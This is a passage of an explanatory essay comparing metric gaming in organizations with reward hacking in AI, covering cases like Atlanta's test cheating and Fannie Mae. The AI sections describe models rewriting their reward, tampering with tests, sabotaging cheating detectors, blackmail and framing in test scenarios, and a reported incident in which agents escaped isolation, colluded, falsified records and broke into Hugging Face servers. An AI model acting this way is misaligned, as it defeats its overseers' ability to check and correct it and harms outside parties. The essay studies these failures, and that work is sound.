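Both results can be right. Someone who adds a little to his own score can tell himself each time that it is hardly different from last time. A bribe needs another person's cooperation, and it is difficult to offer one without realizing it. In real organizations, cheating can also grow for reasons other than habit, such as Atlanta's rising targets.

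Neither result deserves much weight without independent replication. Research on dishonesty has had serious problems. In 2021, for example, a journal retracted a prominent 2012 paper on signing honesty pledges after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data. The experiments are also short, and a student who cheats in one for a few dollars doesn't risk prison or have a career to protect.

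The bribery experiments are closer to escalation because paying off the official who picks the winner is an attempt to capture an overseer. If people tend to do that without first gaming in smaller ways, a record of minor gaming may do little to predict it. But these participants had no false score to hide when they decided whether to pay. In a more relevant experiment, participants could inflate a score over several rounds and would then learn that someone was about to check it. Researchers would compare the share who tried to bribe the checker with the share among people who had never had a chance to cheat.

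## What separates gaming that stayed local from gaming that spread

Large samples give a rough idea of how often gaming goes further, but little evidence of why it does so in one place and not another. The five cases are more useful for that. The table splits the school and Soviet cases in two because gaming went further in Atlanta than in Chicago, and further in Uzbekistan than in most Soviet factories.

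| Case | Who gamed | What was at stake for them | Overseer they could reach | What they did to it | What ended or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago schools | Teachers, some administrators | Probation or closure of the school | Almost none | Objected to retests and refused a few | Retests by the central office |
| Atlanta schools | Teachers and principals | Jobs, bonuses, reputations | Staff who reported cheating, the district's own investigators | Punished the staff, ignored the investigators' findings | The state's erasure data and special investigators |
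| Gujarat plants | Plant owners and their auditors | Penalties, loss of utilities | The auditors they paid | Chose cheap, lenient ones | Random assignment, central payment and back-checks |
| Soviet factories | Directors, often with buyers | Bonuses and careers | Buyers, local party officials | Shared the fraud or relied on their tolerance | Occasional exposure, usually followed by a mild penalty |
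| Uzbek cotton | Farms and the republic's officials | Political survival, state payments | Officials in the republic and perhaps in Moscow | Bribed them, according to the 1986 decree | Moscow's investigation after Brezhnev died |
| Colombian army | Soldiers and commanders | Leave, medals, promotion | Local courts and witnesses | Blocked or threatened some of them | The press, new rules and special prosecutors |
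| Fannie Mae | Senior executives | Bonuses worth millions | Internal auditors, the regulator's budget | Co-opted the auditors, lobbied against the regulator | OFHEO's examination and the SEC's ruling |

Atlanta, Uzbekistan, Colombia and Fannie Mae count as escalation in the strict sense, because the gamers or their bosses also acted against someone who could expose them. The evidence is weaker for Uzbekistan and Colombia than for Atlanta and Fannie Mae. Chicago is the clearest case of gaming that stayed local. Gujarat's plants didn't need to escalate because their auditors were already captured, and Soviet directors mostly relied on superiors who preferred not to check.

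### High stakes and an overseer within reach

High stakes alone can't be enough to cause escalation. A Chicago principal could lose her school, and a Soviet director who narrowly missed his plan could lose a bonus worth half his salary, yet people in these positions didn't usually try to undermine their overseers. Capturing an overseer doesn't always require high stakes either, since a plant in Gujarat could buy a compliant auditor for about $200.

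In the threshold model from the Colombian case, an officer attacks the court when his stakes exceed the cost of attacking it. The model fits every row of the table, but this is weak evidence for it because nobody measured the costs beforehand. Whether or not someone attacks an overseer, the model can explain the outcome afterward by placing his stakes above or below the threshold.

In all four escalated cases, the people gaming the metric had some way to act against an overseer. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can demote an official they have no authority over. It's more informative that they used whatever powers they already had. Atlanta's officials controlled personnel files, so they wrote reprimands; Fannie Mae employed lobbyists, so it went to Congress; and Colombian officers commanded armed men, so witnesses had reason to fear them.

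In the cases that came to light, gaming ended only when an authority outside the gamers' control, such as the state of Georgia, prosecutors from Moscow or the SEC, stopped it.

### Superiors who share the number, and a past to hide

People who game a metric can go further when their superiors depend on the same false number. In Atlanta, complaints went to officials whose own records would suffer if the complaints were true. Colombian commanders ranked units by kills. At Fannie Mae, the superiors themselves did the gaming, and the board relied on them for information. The heads of Chicago's schools and Gujarat's pollution board had less to lose if the truth came out, and both worked with economists to find it.

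But ordinary Soviet factory directors also had superiors who were judged by the same number, and they seldom attacked anyone. They rarely needed to, because a party secretary who wanted the false figure would protect it without being bribed or threatened. A shared number can therefore make capturing superiors unnecessary, even though it also makes it easier.

Whether past falsehoods still had to be hidden separates the cases better. Atlanta's schools had to fake more points each year to beat the previous year's fake score, and Fannie Mae's missing expenses carried over into the next year. In Colombia, a single murder was enough to require a cover-up. In Gujarat, by contrast, an honest reading might make a plant look bad, but it wouldn't prove that last year's reading was false. In Chicago, the pupils moved on to another teacher, whose results suffered when their scores fell back.

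One exception is the tank factory in Cheliabinsk, which fell further behind each month but, as far as the files show, attacked no one. A ten-year fraud involves many lies, but it has also had ten years to provoke a complaint. The order of events is also uncertain, because lies can accumulate after somebody has already silenced the overseer.

### When scrutiny begins to bite

Scrutiny seems to affect when people attack an overseer more than whether they do. CFO's *Fannie, Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006) reports that Senator Bond asked for two investigations of OFHEO in 2004. The special examination had begun the year before. Companies in general also lobby more once the SEC investigates them. But in Atlanta, a director pushed out Michael Milstead after he spoke up in 2008, well before the state released its erasure data. Colombian officers also committed most of their murders while they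 had little to fear from investigators.

In Gujarat, tougher scrutiny led the dirtiest plants to clean up. They may have responded differently from Fannie Mae because it was easier for them to stop lying. A plant could treat its waste water and submit honest readings from then on, but Fannie Mae couldn't publish honest accounts without admitting that years of earlier ones were wrong. If so, organizations are most likely to fight scrutiny when they have the most past lies to hide. A new auditor might meet less resistance by agreeing to leave old reports alone, though such an amnesty would also reward people for having lied. This explanation is a guess based on two very different cases.

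All four escalated cases had high stakes, an overseer the gamers could influence, and past gaming to hide. Their superiors were also judged by the same number, if Fannie Mae's executives count as their own superiors. However, ordinary Soviet factories also had high stakes and superiors judged by the same number, and recent scrutiny isn't necessary for escalation. Seven cases are too few to properly test five conditions, especially when whoever chose the conditions already knew how the cases ended.

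### Influence without fraud

People also put pressure on decision makers in organizations where nobody has faked a number. In a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts describe how employees spend time and ingenuity trying to sway decisions about pay, promotions and budgets. Economists call these efforts influence activities. Employees do this even if the person in charge is wise and incorruptible, because she has to get much of her information from the people her decision will affect.

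Suppose a manager will give a £10,000 raise to one of two equally good employees. If one of them spends 50 hours making his case and the other doesn't, his chance of getting the raise goes from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth £3,000 to him. His colleague makes the same calculation, so both spend the 50 hours. Each still has a 50 per cent chance, and the firm has lost 100 hours of work.

The manager could try to ignore all this, but Milgrom and Roberts argue that she can't credibly promise to. She might announce that she'll promote whoever produces the most, but when the time comes she'll want the person whose training and credentials best suit the new job. Employees who expect this will neglect their work to polish their credentials.

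Milgrom and Roberts (1988) compared three remedies: limiting access to decision makers, changing the firm's criteria to favour people who do productive work, and paying people directly to spend their time well. They found that an efficient firm uses such payments only as a last resort. They wrote in 1990 that large Japanese firms left employees less to lobby for by offering lifetime employment, small pay differences and promotion based largely on seniority.

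A fixed rule will sometimes produce a bad decision, as when promotion by seniority selects a poor manager. Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, follows the 1988 essay in arguing that rigid practices can be worth having even when they look inefficient. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, suggests that firms should limit discretion most over decisions that matter a lot to the people affected but little to the organization.

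Gujarat's choice of auditors fits that description well. Which firm audits which plant matters a great deal to the plant and the firm, but it hardly matters to the pollution board, provided all the firms are competent. The board therefore loses little by letting software assign the auditors.

Limiting access can also protect a fraud. Fannie Mae barred its head of internal audit from going directly to the board's audit committee. An honest firm that was tired of lobbying might do the same, and its directors would then hear less about what was going wrong.

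The theory of influence activities explains why people pressure their overseers without assuming that anyone enjoys power. But it is about employees seeking a raise and leaves out the fear of prison, so it explains Fannie Mae's letters to Congress better than it explains threats against a Colombian witness.

### Many small gamers and a few large ones

Fannie Mae spent years fighting for a weaker regulator, while there is no evidence that Chicago's cheating teachers campaigned for weaker test security. Money and rank explain part of the difference, as do numbers.

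Suppose a weaker audit rule would be worth $10 million in total to those it helps, and a campaign for it would cost $1 million. A single company that got the whole benefit would net $9 million. Ten equal companies would gain $1 million each, so none would profit from paying for the campaign alone, but they could meet and split the cost. Ten thousand teachers would gain $1,000 each. If the campaign succeeded, each teacher would get her $1,000 whether or not she had contributed, and her contribution would almost certainly not decide the result, so she has good reason to leave the campaign to others.

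This is the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a later dictionary article, Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, wrote that the incentive to act for the group shrinks as the group grows and disappears in very large ones. Large groups can get around the problem if they have "selective incentives", which reward or punish members according to whether they contribute. Some unions, for example, make membership a condition of employment. (Later theorists found exceptions to the effect of size, particularly when extra members don't dilute the benefit.)

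In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson calls a large company with its own political interest a "group of one". He describes lawyers, former officials and retired congressmen in Washington who serve such companies for a fee. Fannie Mae was nearly a group of one, since only Freddie Mac shared its regulator. Whole industries can often organize too, because many have few firms. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

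The people who would have gained from a stronger regulator had the same problem as the teachers. Each taxpayer had very little at stake in OFHEO's budget, and most taxpayers don't belong to any organization that acts for them. In a 2004 memo that OFHEO quotes, Daniel Mudd recalled that Fannie Mae "always won" and had faced "little organized political opposition".

The free-rider problem applies to changing a rule, which would help every gamer, but not to seeking a private favour. A plant in Gujarat that hired a lenient auditor kept the whole benefit for itself. Hundreds of plants could therefore each capture an auditor while the law requiring audits stayed in place. Small gamers may well corrupt the overseers nearest to them, but they will seldom change the rules unless they already have an organization, and that organization might not take their side. Atlanta's teachers' union, for example,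 reported the cheating.

### Whether bureaus always want more

If officials always wanted more money and staff, they would seek them whether or not they had a score to protect, and gaming would explain very little. The economist William Niskanen famously argued that government bureaus try to maximize their budgets and often succeed, because the legislature or other sponsor that funds them is weak and poorly informed.

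McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, made the first direct tests of Niskanen's theory. The theory predicts that demand for public services should appear elastic, meaning that governments buy much more of a service when its price falls. Existing studies supported neither this prediction nor a related one about demand for public employees.

*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (Dolan, 2002) found that senior American federal officials tended to want less government spending than the public did, even in areas their own departments ran. This counts against Niskanen's view that bureaucrats seek larger budgets, although the officials' survey answers may not match the budgets they actually request.

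The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) calls the overall record mixed and notes that any test depends on assumptions about how the sponsor oversees the bureau. Niskanen (1996) later described his original framework as clearly incomplete. Some bureaus surely pursue bigger budgets, but the evidence doesn't support treating this as the normal aim of people in organizations. That conclusion fits reasonably well with the behavior of the American managers who chose a quiet life over building empires once new laws protected them from takeovers.

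### Did power come first?

Gaming may not have led to power. The people who acted against overseers may already have been powerful, and may have used that power to protect a false number just as they would have to protect anything else.

The dates mostly support this. In Atlanta and Uzbekistan and at Fannie Mae, most of the power people used predated the gaming that investigators documented. In Atlanta and at Fannie Mae, people also used that power in disputes unrelated to false numbers.

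Fannie Mae's gaming may have started early enough to help build its power. OFHEO wrote that the company turned its financial success, including 15 straight years of double-digit growth in earnings per share, into "enormous political influence", but it's unclear how much of that growth was false, if any. OFHEO's detailed evidence of false accounts starts in 1998, though a passage of its report headed "A Long History of EPS Manipulation" goes back to bonus targets from 1991. Before the 1998 results came out, an executive named Lawrence Small also warned Raines that the company's "piggy bank" and "magic bullets" couldn't make up the shortfall, which suggests that executives had adjusted earnings before.

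The best evidence against the view that power alone explains gaming comes from Colombia. Colonels continued to lead brigades after the rewards ended and scrutiny increased, but officers almost stopped murdering civilians to inflate kill counts, so having power over a district wasn't enough to cause the killings. This is evidence about gaming, however, and the evidence that rewards led officers to attack courts is much weaker.

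Prior power therefore better explains who was able to act against an overseer. The false number helps explain when they acted and whom they targeted, as with Fannie Mae's attempts to replace Falcon in 2004. None of the cases offers good evidence that gaming made anyone want power who hadn't wanted it before. That may be because it doesn't happen, or because nobody tracked the same people from before they had a number to game.

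### Mostly defensive, with two partial exceptions

Most of the escalation was defensive. Atlanta's officials seem to have wanted to protect the scores and their own reputations, and the investigators didn't describe them using their control over witnesses to gain anything outside the district. Soviet directors wanted the planners to leave them alone. Colombian officers who interfered with courts had murders to hide. Fannie Mae's 2004 campaign had a fairly narrow aim, to discredit one examination and remove the man who had started it.

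Open-ended power-seeking appears most clearly at Fannie Mae, whose executives expected to write the rules that applied to them. It probably also appeared in Uzbekistan, where Rashidov's network was useful for much more than cotton. In both cases, the power-seeking seems to predate most of the gaming that investigators documented. Some Colombian officers also faked kills to win promotion, but their ambition led to the gaming.

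These cases probably make open-ended power-seeking look rarer than it is. To distinguish it from efforts to protect a false score, one has to see what people do once the score is safe, and investigators mostly arrived when it was already under threat. Atlanta is a partial exception, because its scores went largely unchallenged for years and its officials still don't appear to have sought control outside the district. But an official who faked his figures, replaced his auditor and went on to run a ministry might have passed for a capable administrator and never been investigated.

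## What AI systems trained on imperfect scores have done

Researchers can train one copy of an AI model on tests it can cheat and another on tests it can't, then see whether the copy that learned to cheat behaves worse elsewhere. Nobody ran this kind of comparison on the people in the human cases. Some models that learned to cheat have gone on to sabotage work or frame a colleague in made-up scenarios, though results vary a lot between models. In July 2026, AI agents that were trying to cheat on a test broke into a real company.

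### How a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking is metric gaming by an AI system. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts lists of numbers, and tests it on three lists. The model can write a real sorting function, or one that recognizes the three lists and returns the right answer for each. The second version passes every test but can't sort any other list.

AI companies train models to write code partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One common method has the model attempt each task several times and compares each score with the average. Suppose a test contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass it. The model makes eight attempts, of which seven are honest and score 0, and one cheats and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above it and each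 honest attempt is 0.125 below. Training then makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained AI systems on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Some runs never discovered the cheats, but those that did were cheating nearly 100 per cent of the time by the end of training, which usually took only 24 steps.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a research survey, argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of isolated bugs, partly because large models can reason about how they are evaluated. A model that can do that might also try to influence the evaluation.

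### Small cheats and a few larger ones

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the first well-known test of whether reward hacking escalates. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks in which the cheating became more serious. The model first earned rewards for flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics, and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it access to what looked like the code that calculated its reward, which it had never seen in training.

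The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed what it had done. A model that hadn't trained on the earlier tasks never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

The model did escalate from gaming a score to changing the rules behind it, but very rarely, and the researchers had designed the steps leading there and rewarded the model for taking most of them. The experiment doesn't show that a model would do the same in ordinary training. It also couldn't show what a model would do once it controlled its reward, because the trial ended at that point.

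For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained several models to imitate about a thousand examples of an assistant harmlessly exploiting a flawed scoring method on small jobs, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then cheated on new kinds of tasks too. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including fantasies about ruling as a dictator, and tried to avoid being shut down in made-up scenarios. Other models showed less of this. However, the models learned to cheat by copying examples, which may affect them differently from discovering that cheating raises their scores.

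### When the developer permits the cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used coding tasks from the company's real training that they knew a model could cheat on. Because the model might not have found the cheats by itself, they described them in its instructions or in made-up documents added to its earlier training. They then rewarded the model for passing the tasks' tests and, as it learned to cheat, measured its behaviour on tasks that didn't involve passing tests.

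The model got worse on all of these measures at about the time it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to help with a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project in 12 per cent of trials. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses involved private reasoning about harmful goals and how to hide them behind a friendly answer. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent.

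Sabotaging a tool for detecting cheating is very close to acting on an overseer. The researchers reduced such misbehaviour by adding a line to the model's instructions during training that described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (October 2026) lists five versions of the wording, ranging from encouragement to condemnation. The most permissive asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this will help the developers find weaknesses in their tests. The harshest says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

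The usual explanation is that a model learns from human writing that cheating goes with other kinds of bad behaviour, so training that rewards cheating against the developer's wishes strengthens the other bad behaviour too. When the developer has asked for the cheating, the model is just following instructions. This suggests that learning to exploit a score doesn't by itself lead to attacks on overseers, and that a lot depends on whether exploiting the score breaks a rule.

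### What other researchers found

Anthropic's training methods and models are private, so outsiders had to rebuild the experiment with models that anyone can download. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models cheated consistently, but their misbehaviour elsewhere was inconsistent.

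Two of their tests bear directly on power. In the monitoring test, the model learns that its organization is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and finds information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In the framing test, the model works for an investment firm that will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can invent a violation and blame a colleague.

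The table shows the share of trials in which models misbehaved after learning to cheat. Models behaved worst in the runs with hints in the instructions, so those runs aren't typical.

| Model | How it learned about the cheats | Monitoring test | Framing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Hints in its instructions | 1% and 2% | 18% and 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Hints in its instructions | 7% | 27% |
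| GPT-OSS 20B | Hints in its instructions | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Made-up documents | 4% and 10% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Made-up documents | 9% and 15% | 25% and 15% |

The 65 per cent figure is alarming, but the same model misbehaved in only 4 per cent of the monitoring trials. A general drive for power should have raised both figures. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, misbehaved hardly any more after it learned to cheat from hints, and it behaved better than before when the researchers combined hints with documents. Cheating may not explain all of the increase in the smallest model's misbehaviour, because a copy trained on tests it couldn't cheat on also behaved slightly worse.

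Jose and Stastny, who worked with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model than most of those in the table. The model became more misaligned across a mix of tests, including versions of the two above, in runs where it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. Inoculation prompting prevented the change, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it. The replications' results therefore differ on whether the remedy works as well as on the size of the problem.

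Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and held to this view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the chance that the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents is 1 in 126.

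This result is a reason to be cautious about judging a model's motives from its opinions. The model approved of cheating as a way to serve its developers, yet the cheating still occurred alongside blackmail and false accusations.

Models that learn one way to cheat take up other kinds of cheating more readily than sabotage, though even the spread to other cheating depends on the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models carried hacks they had learned into new subject areas. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models were trained on some exploits and then given the chance to use unfamiliar ones. Qwen models used the new exploits more only when the researchers asked them to, while GPT-OSS models used them more whether or not they were asked.

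These experiments are good evidence that learning to cheat can cause a model to act against its overseers, since the comparison models differ mainly in whether they learned to cheat. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the scenarios are fictional and give the model a motive and an opportunity in the same set of emails. Researchers are also more likely to publish a finding that a model resorted to blackmail than a finding that it only cheated on its coding tests, so the published results may exaggerate the problem.

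### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case involved real systems and happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

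OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the main source on what the agents were trying to do. (METR is an organization that tests AI models. It took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.)

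The ExploitGym test asks an agent to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't be used that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

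Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, which let them work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed using the cheat alone.

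Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past an overseer that didn't exist. They tried to replace their targets with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the scoring. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find material from other runs of the test that would help them understand how the scorer worked.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the AI systems ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level control over one group of connected machines. But METR found no sign that they learned anything useful there about the scorer, and they never found a general way to fool it during the days METR studied.

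The agent's belief that there was a stricter check seems to have made things worse. An agent that expected the simple cheat to work would have had no reason to go to Hugging Face. This is the danger, raised at the start, of removing an easy way to cheat while leaving the incentive in place, although one incident can't show how common it is.

### Two months of warning signs

The agents' behavior escalated gradually. On 8 May, during training, an agent couldn't open some files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried, unsuccessfully, to break through the server that supplied its software. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking others to upload a file it was missing. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and on 26 June some of them gained administrator control of the server.

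On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and OpenAI found the break-in. It closed the gap and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day the agents were exchanging messages again by another route. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

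Different agents took these steps while working on different tasks, so the steps don't show one agent growing bolder. Many of the agents had a task they couldn't complete by permitted means and a server they could reach. That fits the idea that the same incentive produces both small and large violations.

The agents may also have learned the behaviour in training. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says had trained during the weeks when agents could reach the message board and the internet. If runs that used this access scored better, training would have reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested this.

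### What the agents were looking for

METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new participants. Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators used another AI model to label the reasons it contained. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
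| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. METR concluded that the attack was primarily about how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

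Earlier accounts put more emphasis on the agents' search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also says the agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions. METR's explanation is more convincing because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But the two motives overlap, since a record of a successful attempt could contain both an answer and a clue about how the scorer had judged it.

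These numbers are less reliable than they look, because METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assigned the labels, also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what the model is doing. Golechha and colleagues found that some of their models worked through a problem honestly in writing, then submitted a cheat they hadn't mentioned. But the agents at OpenAI were often frank. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

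### Whether they wanted the access for anything else

Several things suggest that they didn't. An agent that coordinated hundreds of others hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so it may have run out of time. As far as METR could tell from their reasoning, the agents that tampered with records of their own actions were trying to fool the automated scorer. They rarely wrote about hiding from people.

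Some agents also held back from using power they had. One had credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to on ethical grounds, but continued with the rest of the attack. Another could have emailed the owner of a private dataset from a stolen account. It asked the other agents first, one objected, and it didn't send the email. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

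Other evidence fits less well with the idea that the agents cared only about a score. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and nearly half were exploring opportunistically. Some of this behavior could still have been aimed at the score, since an agent that doesn't know how the scorer works may find almost any access useful. One agent that had obtained credentials for another company's service wrote that the group hadn't prohibited using them outside Hugging Face and that it was free to see what they could reach.

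Many agents also helped the group even when doing so hurt their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results might help others cheat. Others put their own scores first. One had planted a device to report on the scorer after its run ended, then removed it minutes before submitting because the device might have caused the agent's task to fail. An agent that gives up its own score to make the group more capable isn't simply maximizing that score, though the group was still trying to pass the same test.

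OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. An investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence went further, calling the incident "a major warning shot". It can be one even if no agent sought power for its own sake, because agents that were only trying to pass a test took over part of another company's systems. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

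Most reward hacking doesn't go nearly this far. A model passes a coding test by returning the expected answers, and the run ends. These cases offer limited reassurance, because the model has no chance to do anything else. The 700 attackers were also a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched, but nobody has published how many of the others cheated without joining the attack, so there's no way to calculate how often cheating escalates.

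The agents on the message board never believed that their scores were safe, so the incident can't show what they would have done with their access if they had. A large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because something outside the test shut them down. Some of the rest went back to breaking into OpenAI's own software server and gained administrator credentials again on 13 July. METR doesn't know whether they used these credentials, or for what. METR didn't investigate the further break-ins to OpenAI's systems after that date.

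A researcher could run the missing test in a sealed copy of the system. Agents would gain extra access while trying to pass. The researcher would then tell them, with plenty of time left to run, that they had passed and that nobody would check the score again. If they stopped using the access, that would suggest they had acquired it only for the score, but if they kept extending it, the score couldn't be the whole explanation.

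## Whether the comparison with organizations carries over to AI

Nobody has yet tested what a group of AI agents does with the access it has gained after being told that its scores are safe. For now, expectations about more capable systems are based partly on how people in organizations have behaved, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how much to trust the comparison between organizations and AI.

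### Christiano's prediction and Hanson's reply

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects trouble from two sources. One is that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it's easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. A company that AI systems run for profit might start by selling things customers want. Eventually, he thinks, it would profit mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, and even extorting and stealing. People would patch the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand.

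Christiano also worries about AI that seeks influence whatever its task. Developers give more work and more access to systems that score well, so an AI that wanted influence would have good reason to score well, and training would favour it just as it favours an AI that simply wants to do the job. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system, but it scares him that many different goals would make influence useful. He is a little reassured that training changes a model gradually, so the model may learn to do roughly the right thing before it's sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. On balance, he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

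Capturing a regulator to protect a profit figure is the kind of escalation seen at Fannie Mae, whereas an AI that wanted influence whatever its task would be seeking power in the open-ended sense. Christiano says the early stages wouldn't look very different from corporate lobbying. He also doesn't treat disaster as certain. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, that failing to align AI might make the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation.

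The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this sounds like an agency problem, and that economists have studied those at length without finding anything so dramatic. His argument relies on agency rents, which are what an agent gains beyond normal pay because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

An example adapted from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the idea. A day's digging at a gold mine yields $2,000 if the miner strikes gold and $500 if he doesn't. Hard work raises the chance of a strike from one in three to two in three, and the miner would want $40 for the extra effort. An owner who could watch him would pay him $40 to work hard and keep $1,460 on average.

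But she can't watch him, and he has no savings for her to fine, so she offers a bonus for striking gold. The bonus has to be $120, because hard work raises his chance of getting it by only a third. He then earns $80 on average for $40 worth of effort, and the other $40 is his agency rent. The owner keeps $1,420, still far more than the $1,000 she would get from an idle miner.

If *c* is the cost of the effort, and *p* and *q* are the chances of success with and without it, then:

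rent = *cq*/(*p* − *q*)

When luck matters more, the rent grows. If hard work raised the chance of a strike only from 45 to 55 per cent, the bonus would have to be $400 and the rent would be $180. The owner would pay $220 on average for an extra $150 of gold, so she would let the miner idle. Hanson calls this kind of loss agency failure, because the principal gets less of what she wants even if the agent earns no rent. But an owner who understands her mine can always stop offering the bonus, so the loss isn't a catastrophe.

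This calculation doesn't include the miner's intelligence. Hanson points out that economists usually assume agents reason perfectly, and still find that those agents earn modest rents. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when outcomes are noisier, when people are impatient, when an agent is hard to replace and when agents can coordinate easily. They haven't found that these problems get worse just because agents are smarter. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse by picking cleverer ones.

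The example is less comforting if the child has to compete with other rulers. If a rival hires brilliant advisers, the child has to hire some too and follow advice he can't check. He may become richer but have less and less say in what happens to his kingdom.

Hanson thinks the burden of argument falls on people who say that AI is radically different from the agents economists know, though he doesn't claim to have proved that AI will be safe. He also thought it was too early to put much effort into solving the problem, a view that was easier to hold in 2019 than after the break-in at Hugging Face.

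### Losses that agency rents leave out

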